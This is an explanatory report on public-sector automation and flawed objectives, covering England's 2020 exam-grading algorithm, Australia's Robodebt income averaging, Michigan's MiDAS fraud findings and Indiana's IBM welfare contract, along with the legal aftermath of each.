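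Results rose at every type of school, though unevenly. The table covers the main types:

| Type of school or college | A or above, 2019 (%) | A or above, 2020 (%) | Change (points) | Change at C or above (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-paying) | 43.9 | 48.6 | +4.7 | +2.3 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8 | 21.8 | +2.0 | +2.5 |
| Academy | 23.6 | 25.3 | +1.7 | +1.9 |
| Selective state school | 36.0 | 37.2 | +1.2 | +0.2 |
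| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5 | 20.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

Ofqual attributed the uneven rise to normal year-to-year differences, but its own figures make that hard to accept. The changes at these five types of school differed by at most 0.8 points between 2018 and 2019, but by up to 4.4 points the following year.

The rule for small groups is a more likely explanation. It let teachers' generous grades stand in small classes, which are common in fee-paying schools and rare in large colleges. The pattern across subjects fits this. In German, 70 percent of schools had groups small enough to keep their teachers' grades, and the share of A and A* grades rose by 13.3 percentage points. In psychology, 8 percent did, and the share rose by half a percentage point. Ofqual had foreseen some inflation but decided that offsetting it by marking down the larger groups would be unfair to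 them.

Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) found that the model adjusted teachers' grades to a similar degree across socio-economic groups. The cuts were larger for better-off pupils at A and A*, and larger for poorer pupils at lower grades.

### What the accuracy tests measured

Before choosing the model, Ofqual tested it on 2019, when there were real exam results to compare it with. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the model came within one grade of the actual result for more than 90 percent of pupils. That count excludes schools with fewer than ten entries in the subject. At GCSE, which has more grades, the model reached the same accuracy in 12 of 22 subjects.

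These figures overstate the model's accuracy in two ways. Ofqual assumed that schools would rank their pupils in the right order, but earlier research found a correlation of between 0.76 and 0.85 between teachers' estimates and actual grades, where 1 would be perfect agreement. And "within one grade" counts Ruth's A as accurate even if she would have earned an A*, although one grade can decide a university place. Ofqual replied that ordinary exams are uncertain too. It compared how often the model gave exactly the right grade with how often examiners' marking produces the grade a senior examiner would give, and found similar ranges. But that comparison also assumed that the schools' rankings were correct.

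### Was the target wrong?

Williamson asked for a spread of grades similar to earlier years, and the exam boards produced one that was slightly more generous. There were good reasons to keep grades in line with those years. In past studies, about half of teachers' estimates were right, a third were too high and a sixth were too low. When Ofqual interviewed teachers in 2020, almost all said they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Some schools were more generous than others, so using the raw estimates would have disadvantaged pupils with strict teachers, as well as pupils from 2019 and 2021, who would compete with the 2020 group for places and jobs.

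Evidence supported even the decision to ignore whether a school was improving. In 2015 and 2016, only 0.8 percent of schools and colleges improved their GCSE results by more than the national average change two years running, so a recent rise is a poor predictor of the next year's results.

The case against the model starts from Ofqual's first aim, which was about individual pupils. The exam boards forecast the spread of grades in each school. Such a forecast can be right about a school but wrong about a pupil there, and in a school with no recent A*s it will be wrong about nearly every pupil who deserved one. The specification didn't limit how far a pupil's grade could fall below the teacher's, so the problem was partly a missing constraint. Requiring someone to review any cut of two grades or more would have meant checking about 25,000 A-level grades, which is a lot of work in a lockdown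 summer but less than 4 percent of the total.

Williamson also wrote that he wanted appeals, the usual remedy, to examine only whether the boards had used the right data and applied the process correctly. Ruth could not have won on those grounds, because her school's data were correct. She could sit the exam in the autumn, after her university course had started.

Ofqual said in its report that it had considered awarding higher grades overall, because it saw a heightened risk of giving pupils grades that were too low and thought the consequences would be more serious than those of being too generous. As reasons against doing so, it cited the sentence about the distribution in Williamson's letter, the credibility of the grades and fairness to other years. Ofqual might have reached a similar result without the letter, since the Act's objective on consistent standards also weighed against higher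 grades. But a more generous national total would not have fixed the problem for Ruth, because the model, whose design Williamson had left to Ofqual, based her grade mainly on her school's past results.

On 17 August, Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, announced that pupils would receive the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher. According to The Independent's *A-level exam chaos*, he accepted that the earlier approach had "caused real anguish and damaged public confidence". Public confidence was one of the Act's five objectives, but the model did not measure it. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms that the final grades followed the new rule. The share of A and A* grades must therefore have been at least the 37.7 percent that teachers had estimated, which was one and a half times the 2019 share.

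### The reviews, and the next cancellation

The Office for Statistics Regulation reviewed the episode across the UK at the request of the Royal Statistical Society. In *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), it declined to judge whether any exam regulator had done well or badly. It found that all four, in England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, had acted with integrity on a very hard task, and that all four models had failed to win public confidence.

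The review's criticisms were mostly about scrutiny. The regulators had been very confident that a model could predict a single grade for each pupil while holding national standards steady, and they had not fully explained the limits of this approach. Few people had checked individual results before pupils saw them, although complaints about large gaps between teachers' grades and final grades were predictable. The review also found limited agreement among professional statisticians on the methods. PublicTechnology reported that Ofqual, England's regulator, turned down help from experts who would not sign a non-disclosure agreement. Ofqual's *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) explains that it held back the exact model until results day because schools could otherwise have worked out their grades early. That is a fair reason for keeping the data secret until August, but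 a weaker one for limiting who could test the formulas in May.

The Office for Statistics Regulation gave ministers more basic advice. They should be clear about what a model is for, ask whether its results would be acceptable even if they were "right", consider other approaches, and schedule checks during development to confirm that the model still serves the policy. Williamson's letter included no such checks. On results day, 13 August, after the boards had calculated the grades, he issued a further direction recalling his overriding priority that pupils should receive grades reflecting the work they had put in.

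The UK Covid-19 Inquiry took evidence on the grades in October 2025. According to Tes, Jon Coles, who runs a large group of schools, testified that he had warned Williamson of "serious unfairness" to hundreds of thousands of young people. Coles said Williamson replied that he might be right but it was too late. Williamson did not recall saying this, but told the Inquiry there had been too much "groupthink" across the UK about standardising grades. BBC News reported that Boris Johnson, prime minister at the time, accepted that the algorithm had not worked. The Inquiry has not yet published its findings on children and young people. Its most recent report, *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026), came out in November 2026 and covers another subject.

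When the government cancelled exams again in 2021, Williamson promised to trust "teachers rather than algorithms". His direction that February called for teachers to assess pupils on a range of evidence (FE News, 2021). In practice this meant mock exams, coursework and essays, according to BBC News. Grades no longer depended on a school's past results, but the change also removed the main protection against generous marking.

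The Department for Education (2026) told the Inquiry that it has made changes since the pandemic and is still developing plans for a future one. But the legal power is the same in the version of the *Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act 2009* current in July 2024, which gives Ofqual the same objectives and the same duty to have regard to a minister's policy. The minister must publish the direction, but the section does not require anyone to first test how it would affect individual pupils.

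## Australia's Robodebt and the savings target

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated scheme that Australia's federal government ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Officials worked towards a savings figure in the federal budget. The target was not set in a minister's letter, as Gavin Williamson had done for English exam grades, and Parliament did not change the rules on who was entitled to what. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), officials demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people using a calculation that the government later admitted had no proper legal basis.

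### What the budget promised and what the law required

In May 2015 the government adopted a budget measure called Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments, which it expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. A Royal Commission later found that most of the savings were to come from one item, Employment Income Matching (*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through Centrelink, would compare the earnings people had reported with those their employers had reported to the tax office. The department had found 866,857 possible overpayments in the three financial years to June 2013 and proposed to review them all, for gross savings of $1.1 billion.

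That is about $1,270 per review. Until then, compliance officers had checked about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. At that pace the new reviews would have taken 43 years, so the savings depended on removing most of the human work. They also depended on the remaining files containing plenty of debt. The Royal Commission thought this unlikely, because a discrepancy does not always mean an overpayment and the officers had probably already found most of the money. The government still extended the measure twice, to cover five more financial years.

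The Social Security Act 1991 based benefits on a person's earnings in each fortnight, so that someone who lost shifts got help when their income fell. People on benefits therefore reported their earnings fortnightly. The tax office's data usually gave only a total for a longer period, which the employer could state as the whole financial year. The budget measure did not change the fortnightly test.

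### How income averaging created a debt

Human Services calculated fortnightly income by dividing the total evenly. Suppose a woman earns $26,000 between July and December, at $2,000 a fortnight, then loses her job and earns nothing from January to June. She claims benefit only in those last six months and reports her income correctly. If her employer gives the tax office a single figure for the whole year, the system divides $26,000 by 26 and treats her as earning $1,000 every fortnight.

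To see the size of the resulting debt, assume a simplified benefit of $500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100:

| | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none | $500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | none | $500 |
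| Benefit due on averaged earnings | no claim | $50 |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | none | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to $5,850, and the department's 10 percent penalty raises it to $6,435, although she owes nothing. If her employer had reported that she worked from July to December, the system would have spread her earnings over the right fortnights and found no debt.

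Students were especially exposed. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. A graduate who starts work in January has half a year of study and half a year of wages in the same tax year.

### Who had to prove the debt

Human Services had for years matched its records with the tax office's and treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. An officer would look through the file, contact the person and, if necessary, require the employer to supply pay details. The department averaged income only in limited circumstances, often after the person had agreed that the result matched what they had earned.

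Under Robodebt, the department sent people the employer's figure and asked them to explain the difference online. If they did not reply, or could not produce enough evidence, it averaged the figure and raised a debt. Some of the earnings dated back about five years, but the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. Replying could also be risky, because some people confirmed the yearly total as correct and were not warned that the department would average it.

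Officials deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact, so the department could have foreseen that it would average the income of many who had never seen a letter. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

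Deanna Amato, who had received benefits as a student, was among those who missed the letters. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) describes how Centrelink sent eight letters to her old address, raised a debt of $2,754 and took her tax refund of $1,709.87. She no longer received benefits, so she had no duty to update her address. After she went to court, Centrelink used its legal powers to ask her former employer and her bank what she had earned, and then put the overpayment at $1.48.

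The department raised these debts with software that used fixed business rules, not machine learning. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* reports that the government had hoped to analyse the data with AI, but Data61, the data-science arm of the national science agency, advised that the data might not be good enough. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of the system as "extremely rigid". Unlike some of the Dutch fraud systems, it did not learn from past cases, so a rule that produced wrong debts stayed the same until somebody rewrote it.

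### The legal warnings

In late 2014, in-house lawyers at Social Services, the department responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The department's policy staff added that debts calculated this way might be wrong. The legal magazine LSJ reports that the Royal Commission found no evidence that Human Services received this advice at the time. But Social Services told Human Services in January and February 2015 that the law would need to change.

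Human Services made the same point in a briefing to ministers that February. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments should develop the proposal and work on the necessary legislation. By 3 March the draft for Cabinet said that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely said that the department would not change how it assessed income. Cabinet's spending committee approved the proposal on 25 March as one of 51 from the social services portfolio, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

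The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have thought averaging had been dropped, because the number of reviews had stayed the same and the expected savings had barely changed. It also noted that an honest proposal would have required Parliament to retrospectively change the rules under which people had already received and spent their benefits.

In September 2016 Human Services expanded the scheme from a trial of about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many wrong debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had opened an inquiry. Social Services gave the Ombudsman a new in-house opinion that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort". The opinion cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, senior officials handed over the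 2014 opinion and said Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the data. That was untrue, because the original proposal had already let people do so.

The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The Ombudsman had relied on the departments he was reviewing for the legal history, so his report helped to prolong the scheme.

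People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which, according to the Federal Court, had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions by 30 May 2017. Human Services corrected the individual debts but neither appealed nor stopped averaging. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz concluded in a draft opinion for Social Services that the law did not permit averaging. The department neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it. Averaging ended only after Madeleine Masterton and Amato sued and the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt by itself.

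### Refunds, settlements and costs

On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged data alone. Eight days later the Federal Court made orders, with the government's consent, that Amato's debt was invalid. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court* quotes Justice Davies as finding "no probative material" to support the assumption that Amato had earned the same amount every fortnight. Because the government conceded, the court never held a full hearing on averaging.

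A class action began on the day of the announcement. In May 2020 the government promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the rest. The Royal Commission put the refunds at $746 million, to about 381,000 people, and the cancelled debts at $1.751 billion. The court's figures are slightly higher, with $751 million collected out of $1.763 billion demanded. By either count, the government had collected less than half of what it demanded.

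The parties settled in November 2020, on the day set for trial. The government agreed to pay a further $112 million, including legal costs, mostly to compensate people for the time it had held their money. The Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021 and declared that a debt was invalid if it was based only on averaged tax data, without evidence of steady earnings.

Evidence from the Royal Commission later led some members of the class to challenge that settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to a much larger one. Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) gives the total as $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation, $13.5 million for legal costs and up to $60 million for administration. The Federal Court of Australia approved the settlement on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The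 new settlement also covers people who developed a recognised psychiatric illness after the death of someone in the class. Justice Beach noted many documented deaths connected to the demands. Most of the compensation had not yet reached people by October 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated that month, schedules fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individually assessed payments for mid-2028.

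The scheme also failed to save money. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, Bill Shorten quotes the Royal Commission's estimate that running the scheme and winding it back cost $971 million. The Commission put the net cost at $565 million after subtracting savings, which implies savings of about $406 million. SBS puts the cost to the government above $2.4 billion, which is close to the sum of the cancelled debts and both settlements, so it seems to count as a loss a large amount that people had never validly owed.

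### Did the savings target cause the failure?

Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, wrote about the lengths to which public servants were "prepared to go to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". In the same passage, quoted in InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023), she condemned "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation. The first remark points to the savings target as an explanation, but the second suggests a different one, that officials knew the method was unlawful and went ahead anyway.

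The years before 2015 give a rough idea of the savings target's effect. Human Services had the same kind of tax data and applied the same fortnightly test, but it averaged income only in limited circumstances. It began averaging automatically after proposing more reviews than its staff could do by hand. The target also explains features unrelated to the legal problem, such as the missing phone number. But the target was not the only change. The government elected in 2013 had made debt recovery a priority, and in January 2015 Morrison had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

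The evidence that officials knew has grown stronger. In 2021 Justice Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he preferred to assume a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, which had more documents and questioned the people involved, found in March 2026 that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they prepared the 2015 proposal. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, including Morrison. It made its findings on the balance of probabilities. It did not refer either official for prosecution because too little of the evidence would be admissible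 in a criminal trial.

In approving the new settlement, Justice Beach allowed the class to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong in which officials know they are acting unlawfully or are recklessly indifferent to whether they are. The settlement means no court will try that claim. The finding against Withnell also complicates the idea that "officials knew", because it means a colleague deceived some of the people drafting the proposal.

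The evidence best supports the view that the savings target made averaging attractive to officials and that concealing the legal problem let it continue. The target alone doesn't explain how an unlawful method got through Cabinet, since governments include savings in most budgets without breaking the law. If the proposal had described averaging and attached the 2014 advice, ministers would have had to ask Parliament for a new rule or accept a smaller saving. But officials had little reason to hide the legal problem except to protect the proposal and its savings.

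Robodebt is an awkward example of a badly specified objective because the fortnightly test in the Act already supplied the limit that the savings target lacked, and officials bypassed it. A savings figure is still a flawed measure, since it counts money recovered but not debts raised against people who owe nothing.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency had made a similar mistake two years earlier. In October 2013 it launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which looked for discrepancies between claims and employers' records. According to a federal appeals court's 2019 summary of the claimants' case, the software spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter and treated any benefit claimed in those weeks as suspect. The agency sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that people had stopped checking, and the software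 could issue a finding of fraud if nobody replied. Claimants were thus accused of deliberate dishonesty, not just of owing money as under Robodebt, and state law set the penalty at up to four times the overpaid benefit.

The penalties went into a state fund that helped pay for the agency's own administration, and its balance grew from about US$3 million in 2011 to more than US$150 million in 2016. That gave the agency a financial interest in finding fraud, though it does not prove that anyone designed the software to raise money. When the agency rechecked about 22,000 findings the software made without human involvement, it reversed 93 percent of them. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process, and the state agreed to a US$20 million settlement that October.

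### Australia's law on automated decisions in 2026

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended changes to the budget process and the law. It said that a budget proposal should state whether it needs legislation to be lawful, and that departments should attach any legal advice on that question. For measures that recover money from welfare recipients, departments should also document the assumptions behind the savings and give them to the finance department to test. These rules address both the savings target and the concealment. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the government had carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on dealings with the Ombudsman.

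Reform of automated decisions has been slower. The Royal Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for them and a body with the power to monitor and audit them. It also said that agencies that automate decisions should explain the process in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and release the business rules for independent experts to examine. In the Department of Social Services' *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission*, the government accepted all the recommendations fully or in principle, but it agreed only to consider a law on automated decisions.

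The framework was still pending in July 2026. *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care as AI safety priorities* (Carolino, 2026) includes it among the considerations for AI policy, and iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* names the attorney-general as the lead. A narrower duty takes effect sooner, on 10 December 2026. Privacy amendments that Parliament passed in 2024 will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, to disclose in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. This disclosure would have told Amato that a computer was involved, but the duty would not have required Centrelink to check her earnings.

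Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, introduced a broader bill on 7 September 2026. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would prohibit unlawful automation by federal bodies and generally stop them from automating decisions that require discretion. Agencies would have to assess the risks beforehand, explain automated decisions to the people affected and keep a human accountable. The bill was at its second reading, when members debate its principles. Bills from independent members rarely become law without the government's support.

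## Indiana's welfare contract with IBM

Several years before Robodebt, the US state of Indiana also tried to remove much of the human work from its welfare system, but through a contract. In December 2006 it signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion agreement for IBM to help process applications for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance, mainly for people on low incomes) and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), a cash benefit. The state ended the agreement after less than three years, and the two sides spent more than nine years in court. One of their main disputes was whether a vendor that misses a target has still done what the contract requires if it pays the agreed sum for missing it.

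The automation was basic. The system scanned documents, put tasks into a computerised queue and sent callers to a call centre, where they spoke to a different operator each time. The court opinions describe no machine learning, and state employees still made the final decisions on eligibility.

### The aims and the metrics

Governor Mitch Daniels called Indiana's welfare system the worst in America. The state's Family and Social Services Administration reported errors in about 35 percent of decisions on long-term nursing care and 25 percent of TANF applications. But Wu and Meyer (2023) note in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* that Indiana's error rates for food stamps were only slightly above the national average and below those of Ohio and Michigan.

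Under the old system, each caseworker looked after a set group of families and met them in person. Daniels wanted people to apply online or by phone instead, a model from Texas. Texas cancelled its contract for a similar system in 2007, after a rollout in two counties wrongly ended thousands of cases.

IBM's contract had more than 160 pages and 44 attachments. The Indiana Supreme Court's *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016) sets out the contract's six policy objectives. The first was "efficient, accurate and timely eligibility determinations". The others covered better access to services, support for clients' independence, compliance with the law, protection of personal information, and policies that stressed accuracy and work. One clause required unclear terms in the contract to be read in line with these objectives, but prevented the objectives from changing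 or expanding IBM's obligations.

Those obligations came from the rest of the contract, which had eight standards for satisfactory performance. IBM had to keep to the contract's terms, follow the agreed schedules, meet the performance metrics, pass the state's audits, attend meetings and file accurate reports on time. The last two standards, which required more judgement, were that the state find the work satisfactory and that IBM make efforts to help the state achieve the policy objectives.

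Schedule 10 of the contract listed the metrics tied to liquidated damages or other payments. The first group, service levels, measured how accurately IBM processed cases. The second, key performance indicators, covered other priorities, especially timeliness. The third set milestones for the move to the new system, and the fourth passed federal penalties on to IBM, such as those for having too few TANF families in work.

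*Postmortem on a Public Sector Contract Collapse* (Heinrich and Malatesta, 2022) draws on the contract, the court records and interviews with people who worked on the project. Heinrich had given expert testimony in the litigation. Heinrich and Malatesta found that Schedule 10 dealt almost entirely with process, including call response times, office staffing, barcodes and the resolution of scanned documents. Its only outcome measure was the share of families in work.

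The service levels were the metrics most likely to reveal wrongful denials, but they would not apply until the new system was running in every county, which never happened. Meanwhile, the two sides agreed to apply some of the KPIs early. This timetable led to one-sided error counting, because IBM could owe money for delays but not, under the service levels, for wrong decisions.

The law firm Pillsbury, in an analysis of the 2012 trial ruling, names the metrics that the state accused IBM of missing. The Supreme Court's opinion doesn't give the target levels, so the table shows results without them:

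| Measure | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Timely processing of applications and renewals | KPI | The trial court found that timeliness metrics were "consistently missing the mark" |
| Call abandonment (callers who hang up before anyone answers) | KPI | The state alleged consistent misses |
| Following the correct procedures | Service level | The state alleged consistent misses; IBM disputed which metrics applied |
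| Accuracy of processing | Service level | Never took effect |
| TANF families in work | Federal penalties | The trial court found a dramatic improvement |
| Move to the new system | Milestones | The system reached 59 of 92 counties |

Missing a metric cost IBM very little. Pillsbury puts the payments at $500 to $5,000 a month, though the state and IBM had not yet set some of the payments. IBM received about $437 million over roughly three years, or $12 million a month on average, so a $5,000 payment was about 0.04 percent of its average monthly income from the contract. Pillsbury argues that payments this small can be worse than no payments, because they imply that the metric doesn't matter.

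The metrics also applied only to IBM, although other companies did part of the work. One person told Heinrich and Malatesta that the main subcontractor, ACS, "did not have to answer to anybody".

### Closing a case without helping the applicant

IBM introduced the system in 12 counties in October 2007, in 27 more in March 2008 and in another 20 that May. Wu and Meyer report that call centres left tens of thousands of calls unanswered after the first rollout. The number of unprocessed documents grew from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009.

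The backlog mattered because a single missing document could end a claim. According to the ACLU, applicants had to send as many as 20 to 30 documents, including bank statements and utility bills. If the file was incomplete at the deadline, the agency denied the application or stopped the benefit. It then sent a notice that gave a standard reason, such as "Failure to cooperate in verifying income", but did not name the missing document. Wu and Meyer found that documents clients had submitted often went unprocessed, and that staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate.

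A denial also ended the wait for a decision. Drawing on a 2018 book by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, Wu and Meyer write that call-centre workers who had fallen far behind sometimes recommended denials too early to make their work look more timely. They advised the applicants to reapply or appeal, which could take months. This improved the timeliness measure but harmed the applicants it was meant to protect. Neither this account nor the Supreme Court's 2016 opinion quantifies the practice, and IBM continued to miss its timeliness metrics.

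The state's lawsuit against IBM contains other examples. One woman missed her renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She phoned the call centre to explain but still lost her benefits. A deaf applicant faced a long delay because the process required a telephone interview.

The state shared the responsibility, since its employees made the final decisions. The agency, not IBM, was the defendant in a class action over the notices, which the Indiana Supreme Court decided in *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012). The court held that the notices violated due process because people could not prepare an appeal without knowing what they had failed to supply. But it let the agency keep denying food stamps for failure to cooperate, although the applicants had argued that federal law allowed this only for a refusal to cooperate. The state had changed the system by then, but a lawyer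 for the applicants said the problem persisted, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal.

Indiana's legislature had already tried to get better information by adding a section to the Indiana Code in 2009. The section, *Contractor responsibilities; report* (2019), requires welfare contractors to report on lost documents, waiting times and abandoned calls, and to supply their monthly KPI reports and the results of an independent audit. It also bars them from counting a referral to a phone or computer as direct help. Contractors must provide error reports, but the section does not specifically require them to report how many denials were wrong.

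### What happened to enrolment

Because the state halted the rollout in January 2009, 33 counties never received the new system. To estimate the system's effects, Wu and Meyer linked records covering nearly 3 million welfare recipients to tax data and compared the change in enrolment in the 59 automated counties with the change in the others. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a statewide recession. They left out the two most populous counties, which were too unlike the rest.

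One year after automation, enrolment was 15 percent lower for food stamps, 24 percent lower for TANF and 4 percent lower for Medicaid than it would otherwise have been. Wu and Meyer attribute these differences largely to how burdensome each program's renewal process was. TANF recipients had to renew every six months and report every change in income, while Medicaid recipients typically renewed once a year. Four years after the system ended, Medicaid enrolment was still 2 percent lower in the counties that had used it.

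The state did not randomly choose which counties to automate, and the automated ones were poorer and more rural. The estimates therefore depend on the assumption that automated and non-automated counties would have followed the same trend without IBM. This assumption has good support, since food-stamp enrolment in the two groups had moved in parallel for 18 years before the rollout.

A stricter process can lower enrolment by removing people who don't qualify, so lower enrolment alone does not prove wrongful denials. Wu and Meyer therefore looked at who was screened out at each stage. At the application stage, the new system tended to screen out less needy people. At renewal, the people who dropped out were needier, with lower earlier incomes, less education and more disability. That pattern is hard to explain if the system was successfully removing people who no longer needed help.

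Losing benefits also affected household finances. In *Effect of Redetermination of Safety-net on Financial Distress and Local Crime*, Bhardwaj and Tabak studied the same staggered rollout using consumer credit records and found that automation increased bankruptcy filings and the number of debts in collection, and lowered credit scores.

### From praise to termination

State officials praised the project for most of 2008. In October, the head of the responsible division gave IBM mostly nines and tens out of ten in a customer survey. In December, Daniels said the new system was far better than the old one. The state also expanded IBM's work eleven times, including to cover applications for a new health insurance plan. Those applications came in much faster than the state had predicted, and recession and floods increased demand further.

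In March 2009, the agency's new head, Anne Murphy, sent IBM a list of 36 problems and asked for a formal plan to correct them. Federal Medicaid officials separately warned the state about long waits, coverage that was wrongly ended, and denials without proper notice of the right to appeal.

The correction plan took effect on 1 July. The next day, Murphy wrote in an internal email quoted by Heinrich and Malatesta that the agency was preparing for a possible breach-of-contract case. She had asked a monitoring contractor to "audit" IBM's timeliness and accuracy; the quotation marks are hers, because she doubted that the work technically qualified as an audit. By this point the state also wanted evidence for a lawsuit, though monitoring done for that reason can still uncover real failures.

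In September the state decided to bring back local offices and more face-to-face contact. It asked IBM to build this hybrid system, but the two sides could not agree on a price. On 15 October the state gave notice that it was ending the contract because of IBM's failures. Daniels publicly blamed a flawed concept and commended IBM for its work.

### Did paying the damages settle the matter?

To end the contract for cause, the state had to prove a material breach, meaning a failure serious enough to justify termination. A lesser breach can still cost the vendor money, but the contract continues. The agreement required the breach to be "material considering this Agreement as a whole", and a series of smaller breaches could together meet that test. The state could instead have ended the contract for convenience, without proving fault, but it would then have had a weaker claim for damages and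 might have owed IBM closing payments.

IBM argued that it had met its obligations on the missed KPIs by paying the liquidated damages. In 2012, after a six-week trial, Judge David Dreyer agreed. He accepted that IBM had consistently missed timeliness metrics but treated the payments as an alternative way of performing the contract. He also found that the state had received substantial benefits, including less fraud, lower administrative costs, a paperless system and more TANF families in work, and that there was no material breach. According to the Court of Appeals of Indiana's *State v. Int'l Bus. Machs. Corp* (2014), IBM's awards at that stage totalled $62.7 million.

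Dreyer listed as one advantage that the state could serve more people, and faster, than before. But unemployment in Indiana had more than doubled, so the number of people on benefits was likely to rise under any system. Wu and Meyer's comparison between counties in the same recession is a better test, and by that test the new system reduced the number of people who got help.

The Court of Appeals reversed the ruling. The majority treated the policy objectives as central to the contract and concluded that IBM had failed at its most basic task, providing timely services to the poor. The Indiana Supreme Court agreed in March 2016 that the breach was material, but it gave the objectives a smaller role. It agreed with IBM that the objectives could not create obligations by themselves. It held that they were relevant because one of the eight standards required IBM to help the state achieve them,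 and because they helped the court interpret unclear terms.

The court then rejected Dreyer's reasoning on the payments. The contract made liquidated damages the only remedy for certain losses, but another part of the same clause expressly preserved the state's right to terminate. IBM's payments therefore did not excuse its failures. The recession and the floods did not excuse them either, because IBM had not used the contract's procedures for seeking relief. The health plan applications were no excuse because IBM had already received extra fees for them. The state's motives and the benefits it had received were irrelevant, since the question was how IBM had performed.

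The court found a material breach based on several factors together, none of which was enough alone. They included the missed timeliness metrics, IBM's failure to help the state achieve its objectives, and the state's reasonable dissatisfaction, which IBM's own executives had confirmed.

Under IBM's reading, a vendor could have kept missing a target as long as it paid the penalties, which were low enough to make timeliness nearly optional. The Supreme Court rejected that reading based on the wider agreement, including its stated purpose, but it did not place purpose above the metrics. The missed metrics were part of the evidence against IBM, and the objectives mattered mainly because the drafters had written them into the standards for IBM's performance. Because IBM had missed its timeliness metrics, the court did not have to decide what would happen if a vendor met every metric by turning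 eligible people away.

The case also shows why it is hard to write a contract that covers every contingency in advance. The drafters assumed that Indiana would have no serious economic downturn and included a procedure for changing the terms if one occurred, but IBM never used it for the recession.

### Nine years in court

The Supreme Court sent the case back for another judge to calculate damages. In August 2017, Judge Heather Welch ruled for the state, according to *Appeals Court Affirms Ruling That IBM Owes Indiana $78M* (Callahan, 2018). She set the state's damages at about $128 million, including $125 million for the extra cost of moving to the hybrid system. She then deducted what the state owed IBM, mainly $49.5 million for equipment and subcontracts the state had taken over. That left IBM owing $78.2 million.

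Welch read the contract as capping direct damages at the same $125 million. The state argued for a higher limit based on the fees it had paid in the final twelve months, which The Indiana Lawyer's *Long-running IBM suit against state back before COA* puts at $158 million. In 2018, the Court of Appeals rejected the state's claims for more money but ruled that IBM should receive interest on its $49.5 million.

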